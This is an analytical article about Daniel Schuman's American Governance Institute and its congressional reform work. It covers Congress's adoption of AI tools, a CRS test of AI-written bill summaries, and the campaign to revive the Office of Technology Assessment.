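Schuman started the American Governance Institute in 2024 as its only employee. The institute has no charitable status of its own, so an established charity, the Fund for Constitutional Government, acts as its fiscal sponsor and receives and manages its money. Roll Call reported that he had raised funds in the preceding months but didn't name the donors. Chris Nehls has since joined him as special policy advisor.

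The American Governance Institute's *About Us* gives a theory behind the method Schuman had used for years. It argues that Congress can still repair itself if reformers find "points of leverage" where a small change alters how the whole institution behaves. The newsletter informs the people who could make such changes, and the institute then works with them directly.

Soon after founding it, Schuman became chair of the Open Government Federal Advisory Committee in September 2024. The panel of 15 experts from inside and outside government advised the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive branch agency that manages federal buildings, purchasing and shared technology. Its main task was to help write the sixth national action plan, a set of promises the United States owed as a member of the Open Government Partnership. The panel held its first public meeting on October 23, according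 to GSA's *Open Government Federal Advisory Committee holds first public meeting* (2024).

The Open Government Federal Advisory Committee never made recommendations. In FedScoop's *GSA terminates Open Government Federal Advisory Committee*, Schuman said the members had just decided how to choose priorities and were inviting outside experts to speak. GSA cancelled a meeting in early February 2025 and closed the committee by email on February 25. Schuman's biographies say he served until March, but the committee had already closed by then.

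In Government Executive's *Advisory government transparency committee terminated* (2025), GSA said it closed the committee to carry out President Trump's February 19 order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. Schuman called the closure part of a "war on open and accountable government". In the American Governance Institute's *Statement on Termination of Open Government Federal Advisory Committee* (2025), he asked Congress to re-create the committee by law, beyond the White House's control, and said the partnership should expel the United States. GSA's explanation describes a general cut, not a judgement on the committee's work, and Trump's order did target advisory panels across the government. But GSA could have argued for keeping the committee if it had valued it. A former member later pointed out, in POGO's *Federal advisory committees a public interest matter*, that the Department of Homeland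 Security had got one of its own advisory councils reinstated that March.

### What the institute says it achieved in 2025

The American Governance Institute's *2025 AGI Accomplishments* makes two large claims about the budget for fiscal year 2026. One is that the institute and its partners got 23 requests into the Legislative Branch bill. The number is plausible after years of practice, and the institute had trained other nonprofits to submit testimony and written a handbook for them. But the account doesn't list the requests or identify who made them, and the total is a poor measure of their importance because a request for a report counts as much as one for money.

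The institute also says it "helped secure" a law that reversed House appropriators' proposals to halve GAO's budget and remove its power to sue when a president illegally withholds money that Congress has approved. Congress did keep GAO's budget at about its previous level in the law it passed that November. The institute lists two letters from the campaign, one from eight organisations and one to Senate appropriators from thirty organisations and ten experts. The cuts needed the Senate's agreement, and Schuman's institute was one of many groups urging senators to refuse. Its claim to have helped is fair, but the letters don't show that the result depended on him.

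The account also wrongly calls the institute the "founder" of the Congressional Data Task Force. House appropriators set up the task force over Schuman's objections, twelve years before the institute existed.

### Objections to the method

Much of the resistance to Schuman's requests has come from people who don't want Congress to spend more on itself. In the same 2018 report that ordered his pay study, the House Appropriations Committee wrote that the legislative branch must set an example of "fiscal restraint". The next year Jaime Herrera Beutler, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee, tried to remove $29 million that Democrats had added to the bill, but lost the vote 28 to 23. Schuman and his allies answer that such thrift is a false economy because Congress needs expert staff to find waste in the rest of the government.

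Another objection is that the method works best on small requests that cost little and that leaders don't mind granting. The House ordered a pay study within weeks of Schuman's testimony. But when a bipartisan coalition asked senators in September 2019 for $300 million more for the legislative branch (First Branch Forecast, 2019), the final increase was about $203 million. And even after dozens of requests had succeeded, House appropriators proposed in 2025 to severely weaken Congress's own auditor.

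The institute replies that reformers can't wait for a mass movement to renew democracy, and that changes inside Congress can produce a "tipping point". This is hard to test, because if Congress hasn't reached that point, it's difficult to tell whether it ever will. But smaller gains, such as the whistleblower office that House offices use, don't depend on reaching that point.

### The institute in 2026

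In January 2026 the United States formally left the Open Government Partnership, eleven months after Schuman said the partnership should expel it. Most of the American Governance Institute's other work has concerned Congress. With the Foundation for American Innovation, it asked Senate leaders to let the public read bills before or during floor debate, since senators and their staff can already see the texts on an internal system. It also joined more than a dozen groups in opposing what the institute called a rushed process for choosing the next head of GAO.

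Schuman has become more ambitious about the House rules. In August he discussed expanded presidential power and lasting democratic reforms on *Rebalancing Power and Modernizing The First Branch of Government*, an episode of the National Academy of Public Administration's podcast Management Matters. By then, the American Governance Institute had spent months developing rules that would let bipartisan groups of members advance proposals without waiting for their leaders. This is a much harder request than a pay study, because those leaders now control much of what reaches a vote. The House will adopt its next rules in January 2027.

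## Advising Congress on artificial intelligence

Schuman's work on AI grew out of his earlier work on data, staffing and expertise. It addresses how Congress should use AI in its own offices and how members can learn enough about the technology to legislate on it.

### From predictions in 2023 to everyday use in 2026

*Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves, 2023), published ten weeks after ChatGPT's public release, described how such tools might help or harm Congress. Congressional offices receive far more email, letters and policy papers than their staff can absorb. The paper suggested that AI could take over some of the routine work, such as drafting press releases and questions for witnesses, summarising hearing transcripts, and searching legislative data for likely co-sponsors.

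They were more doubtful about using AI to draft legislation. In a bill, "shall" obliges an agency to act, while "may" lets it choose. The language models of the time often produced plausible nonsense. They considered a custom drafting tool for Congress but thought it would be expensive and might always make too many errors.

The risks they described came mostly from outside Congress. A hostile government could clone a major donor's voice and call a senator just before a vote. A campaign could send individually worded messages from constituents who don't exist. They thought congressional offices would probably use AI to answer AI-written mail, and they hoped this arms race might make Congress rethink the purpose of such mail and return to meeting people in person.

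Congress has since adopted the routine uses. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an August 2026 Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes staff using AI for speeches, press releases, constituent mail and hearing questions. Both chambers allow Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are in use. In 2023 Senate staff could use chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. They can now use the three approved chatbots with official Senate data.

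The caution about legislation has become outdated faster. One Republican aide told the Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. Under House guidance, staff may use AI to help draft a bill but not to finalise it, so a person must still check the text. Staff also may not enter constituents' information, which limits how much AI can help answer their letters. The Post did not measure how much incoming mail AI now writes, so its report can't show whether the arms race has begun.

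Schuman and his co-authors wanted the House Administration Committee and the House's chief administrative officer to lead a working group on good practice. Those two offices announced a House AI policy in September 2024, but they were the obvious ones for the job, so this is weak evidence that the article influenced anyone.

Enforcement of Congress's AI rules looks poor. Nobody the Post asked could name a staffer whom either chamber had disciplined for misusing AI, and most staff it interviewed didn't know the rules. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation complained to FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools.

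### A coordinator for data and AI

In *Testimony of Daniel Schuman Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee* in March 2026, Schuman made one budget request, for a full-time post in the House Clerk's office to support the Congressional Data Task Force. He had criticised the task force's design in 2012, but now called it "the most significant modernization success" of his 25 years in Washington.

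Kirsten Gullickson of the Clerk's office chairs and coordinates the task force. Schuman said its support staff have too many other duties, and he wanted to give Gullickson a senior colleague who had worked with both Congress and outside groups. That person would help offices share information, avoid duplicating each other's work and hear from the task force more often.

He also recommended that Congress keep its new map of datasets up to date, open it to everyone, and create a similar catalogue of technology projects so that people working with congressional information could see what others were building. The House Administration Committee had already told the chief administrative officer to set AI standards and told offices to list their AI projects. Schuman asked for a more comprehensive framework, a continuing record of AI projects, and an exchange of ideas that drew on foreign parliaments.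 He wanted Congress to encourage internal AI tools, including generative ones, that expand its capacity.

In his testimony, he did not say what the framework should contain, including who should check AI's output and what should happen to staff who break the rules.

Schuman put a data coordinator first because he thinks useful tools depend on accessible, well-described records. For example, to tell an aide whether a new bill repeats one from an earlier Congress, an AI tool needs the text of both bills. Without labelled records, it cannot reliably identify the current version of each. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By* attributes much of the growth in available legislative information to common data standards, which now feed several systems at once.

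As evidence, Schuman cited the latest Congressional Hackathon, where nearly eighty developers used congressional data in a coding session to build seven prototypes. This shows that people build things when they can get the data, though a prototype may never become a tool that staff use.

Better models also can't fix slow publication. According to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*, CRS sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to publish a document that is already available elsewhere, which can delay its analysis by hours, days or weeks.

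Schuman's request was small, as his usually are. For the same hearing, Wilson (2026) asked for $1 million to set up a House office to train members and staff to use AI. In July, First Branch Forecast's *Pulling Threads* was still asking for dedicated task force staff.

### Can AI summarise a bill?

CRS writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov. It has twelve analysts for the job, and thousands of bills get their summaries late or not at all. In March 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House panel that CRS was developing five AI models to help with the summaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024).

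On June 25, 2026, his successor, Karen Donfried, told the House Administration Committee that AI had nearly always failed the agency's tests. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that less than 3 per cent of the results were acceptable. *Pulling Threads* reports in a single sentence that Nick Wagner of Learning Journey AI ran his own test after the hearing and found very high accuracy at very low cost.

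| | CRS test | Wagner's test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) | Shortly after the June 2026 hearing |
| Systems | Six products, in their free versions | "All models mentioned", versions unknown |
| Material | About 1,000 bills; staff reviewed 3,000 summaries | Unknown |
| Judges | CRS employees | Unknown |
| Measure | Accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, at the standard CRS requires for publication | Accuracy, definition unknown |
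| Result | About 3 per cent acceptable | "Extremely high accuracy" |

Even the CRS design is unclear. Six systems summarising 1,000 bills each would have produced 6,000 summaries, but staff reviewed only half that number, so either some systems skipped some bills or CRS graded only part of the output. It is also unclear what instructions the systems received, or whether they could see the laws the bills would amend.

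A CRS summary has to explain how a bill would change existing law, but a bill might only replace "60 days" with "90 days" in some section of a statute. A system given only the bill can report the new number correctly without explaining what the deadline is for. Wagner might have counted that summary as accurate, while CRS would have rejected it, so both results could be right. The CRS figure of 97 per cent is the share of summaries that fell short of publication, and the share containing false statements may have been lower.

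AI models in 2026 are also far more capable than the free chatbots of 2024. If Wagner used current versions, two years of progress could explain much of the gap. CRS could test this by running the same bills through current models and having its analysts grade the results alongside human summaries, without knowing which were which.

*Mix and Match* sensibly asked for details of the method and raised the possibility that newer tools would do better. *Pulling Threads* attributed CRS's verdict on the experiment to a defensive culture at the agency. That is hard to justify, since the paper had just conceded that the test was difficult to evaluate without more details. Schuman may not have written either passage. *Mix and Match* refers to its writers only as "we", and *Pulling Threads*, probably written by his colleague Chris Nehls, refers to "Daniel and I".

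CRS still plans to use AI for seven steps in producing summaries, such as identifying which bills are heading for a vote so that analysts can summarize those first. In an exchange published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried said an AI platform trained on legislative data could later prepare CRS to produce the summaries themselves. The Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for a platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026), and CRS wants another $1.6 million for five specialist staff. The newsletter doubted that CRS would get the extra money and noted that nobody at the hearing had discussed improvements that don't require AI.

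### The office Congress closed in 1995

Some members already treat chatbots as advisers. Senator Tommy Tuberville told the Post that asking ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives was like talking to an expert, although he couldn't be sure it was always correct. Schuman has long wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) so that it would again employ its own experts to advise it on technology.

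The Office of Technology Assessment operated from 1974 to 1995. *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, a 2020 paper by Graves and Schuman for Harvard's Ash Center, reports that at its peak the office had about 140 full-time employees and a budget of $22 million. Its main product was the technology assessment, a study that took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. Staff worked with outside experts and set out policy options without recommending one. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, directed the office. Only the board, the director and committee chairs could request a study.

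Congress cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on November 19, 1995. Some Republicans resented OTA's criticism of Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan, and some thought its staff leaned left. Graves and Schuman give more weight to the new Republican majority's wish to make a symbolic cut to Congress itself before making deep cuts in the executive branch. A witness from the conservative Heritage Foundation praised OTA's work but asked Congress to abolish the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had served on OTA's board, replied that one of its studies, on a planned computer purchase, had saved $368 million, more than sixteen times OTA's peak annual budget.

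In March 2014 Schuman and Amy Bennett of OpenTheGovernment.org, on behalf of sixteen organisations, asked House appropriators to restore the money. Their letter, which appears in POGO's *Groups Call for Congress to Restore Funding to Technology Experts* (2014), cited recent debates over national security and telecommunications and did not mention AI. Most of the signatories were civil liberties and open-government groups. Schuman and Graves made a similar appeal to the Senate in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening Legislative Branch Capacity on Science and Technology* (2019). For this appeal they also recruited FreedomWorks and other groups on the right, whose support mattered because Republicans had led the closure.

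### A smaller OTA beside the auditors

By 2020 Congress had another possible source of technology advice, a science and technology team that GAO, its auditor, had set up the year before. Graves and Schuman considered four options: Congress could do nothing, let GAO's team replace OTA, revive OTA with updated rules, or divide the work between GAO and a smaller successor to OTA. They preferred the last option.

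Graves and Schuman proposed that GAO assess federal programmes and spending, while a new office, the Technology Assessment Service, would study emerging technologies and the regulation of private companies. They praised GAO's early work but doubted that an institution built around audits would be flexible enough for questions such as the ethics of gene editing.

They also wanted to correct OTA's faults. The new office would write some shorter, faster reports, and a request signed by about a tenth of a chamber's members could rank equally with one from a committee leader. To reassure conservatives, the law would direct the office to explore market-based solutions. A new name would also give members who had opposed OTA an excuse to change sides.

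Graves and Schuman calculated that an office with OTA's old budget, $37 million in 2019 dollars, would need to add only about 0.0002 per cent to the country's economic output to pay for itself. But they called a new office "necessary but not sufficient", noting that House committee staff had fallen from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996, which left fewer people to read a long assessment and turn it into law.

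### The National Academy's objection

The National Academy of Public Administration (2019), a nonprofit that studies how government works, had just reached a different conclusion in a study that Congress ordered and CRS commissioned. Thomas (2019), in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, reports that the academy thought OTA or something like it would be a strong source of advice, but hard to establish and vulnerable to the kind of politics that had closed OTA. The academy preferred to strengthen GAO and CRS. It also proposed a science adviser for Congress, whose office would help committees recruit experts and watch for emerging issues.

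Schuman and Graves (2019) replied that December with *Evaluating the 2019 NAPA Report on S&T Policy Assessment*. According to an article on Rep. Sean Casten's website (Office of Rep. Sean Casten, 2019), they suggested that the academy had given too much weight to legislative politics and had not considered how an agency's governance could protect its analysts. In their Harvard paper, they added that the academy had not examined CRS rigorously enough or addressed how to allocate resources.

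The reply is only partly convincing. Good governance can protect analysts from a chairman who dislikes a report, but OTA already had a bipartisan board, and Republicans who had served on it defended it in 1995 and lost. By Graves and Schuman's account, the majority mainly wanted a symbolic cut, and no board can prevent that. But an aide to Representative Mark Takano, a leading supporter of OTA, pointed out that the academy's proposed science adviser would have been at least as exposed. GAO isn't safe either, since in 2025 House appropriators proposed halving its budget.

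The House had approved $6 million to restart OTA, while senators waited for the academy's study. The final spending law for fiscal 2020 did not revive the office, and Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes this largely to the academy's findings. Schuman and Graves still suggested in *Bots in Congress* asking the academy to study Congress's use of AI.

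### The 2026 letter

On November 19, 2026, thirty-one years to the day after Congress closed OTA, Schuman, Graves and others asked House and Senate leaders for $20 million to restart it. They cited AI as the main reason for urgency (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter*, 2026). Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, how to control exports of chips and models, and how to power data centres. Each decision depends on disputed technical facts, such as what AI systems can do and whether safety evaluations are reliable. The signatories wrote that Congress gets those facts from the industry and agencies it is supposed to check.

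They took no side on state AI laws and said their organisations disagreed about how to govern emerging technology. A search found nothing by Schuman on federal override of these laws. His 2023 article, his March testimony and this letter take no position on rules for AI companies or on catastrophic risk.

The letter is more critical of GAO than the Harvard paper was. In 2020 Graves and Schuman wanted GAO's team to keep most of OTA's original mission. In 2026 they and their co-signatories wrote that the "culture, focus, and mission" of GAO and CRS would prevent them from filling the gap. Others still favour GAO. In July the federal National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology released a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), that would establish GAO's technology office in law. The bill would be compatible with the plan Graves and Schuman preferred in 2020, which also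 suggested new legislation for GAO's team.

Takano and four colleagues, one of them a Republican, had introduced their own bill three weeks before the letter (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The bill would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer questions within two weeks (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). OTA's studies took 18 months, and a study of AI that took that long would be out of date when it appeared. But Graves and Schuman had warned in 2020 that too many quick reports would duplicate CRS's work and undermine a new office's authority. The office would need enough specialists to produce both quick answers and longer studies, and $20 million is less than half of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation.

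Takano's bill doesn't specify an amount of funding, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Schuman and his co-signatories asked leaders to fund OTA while the bill's reforms went ahead separately. Their request doesn't depend on the bill because Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so an appropriation alone could reopen the office.
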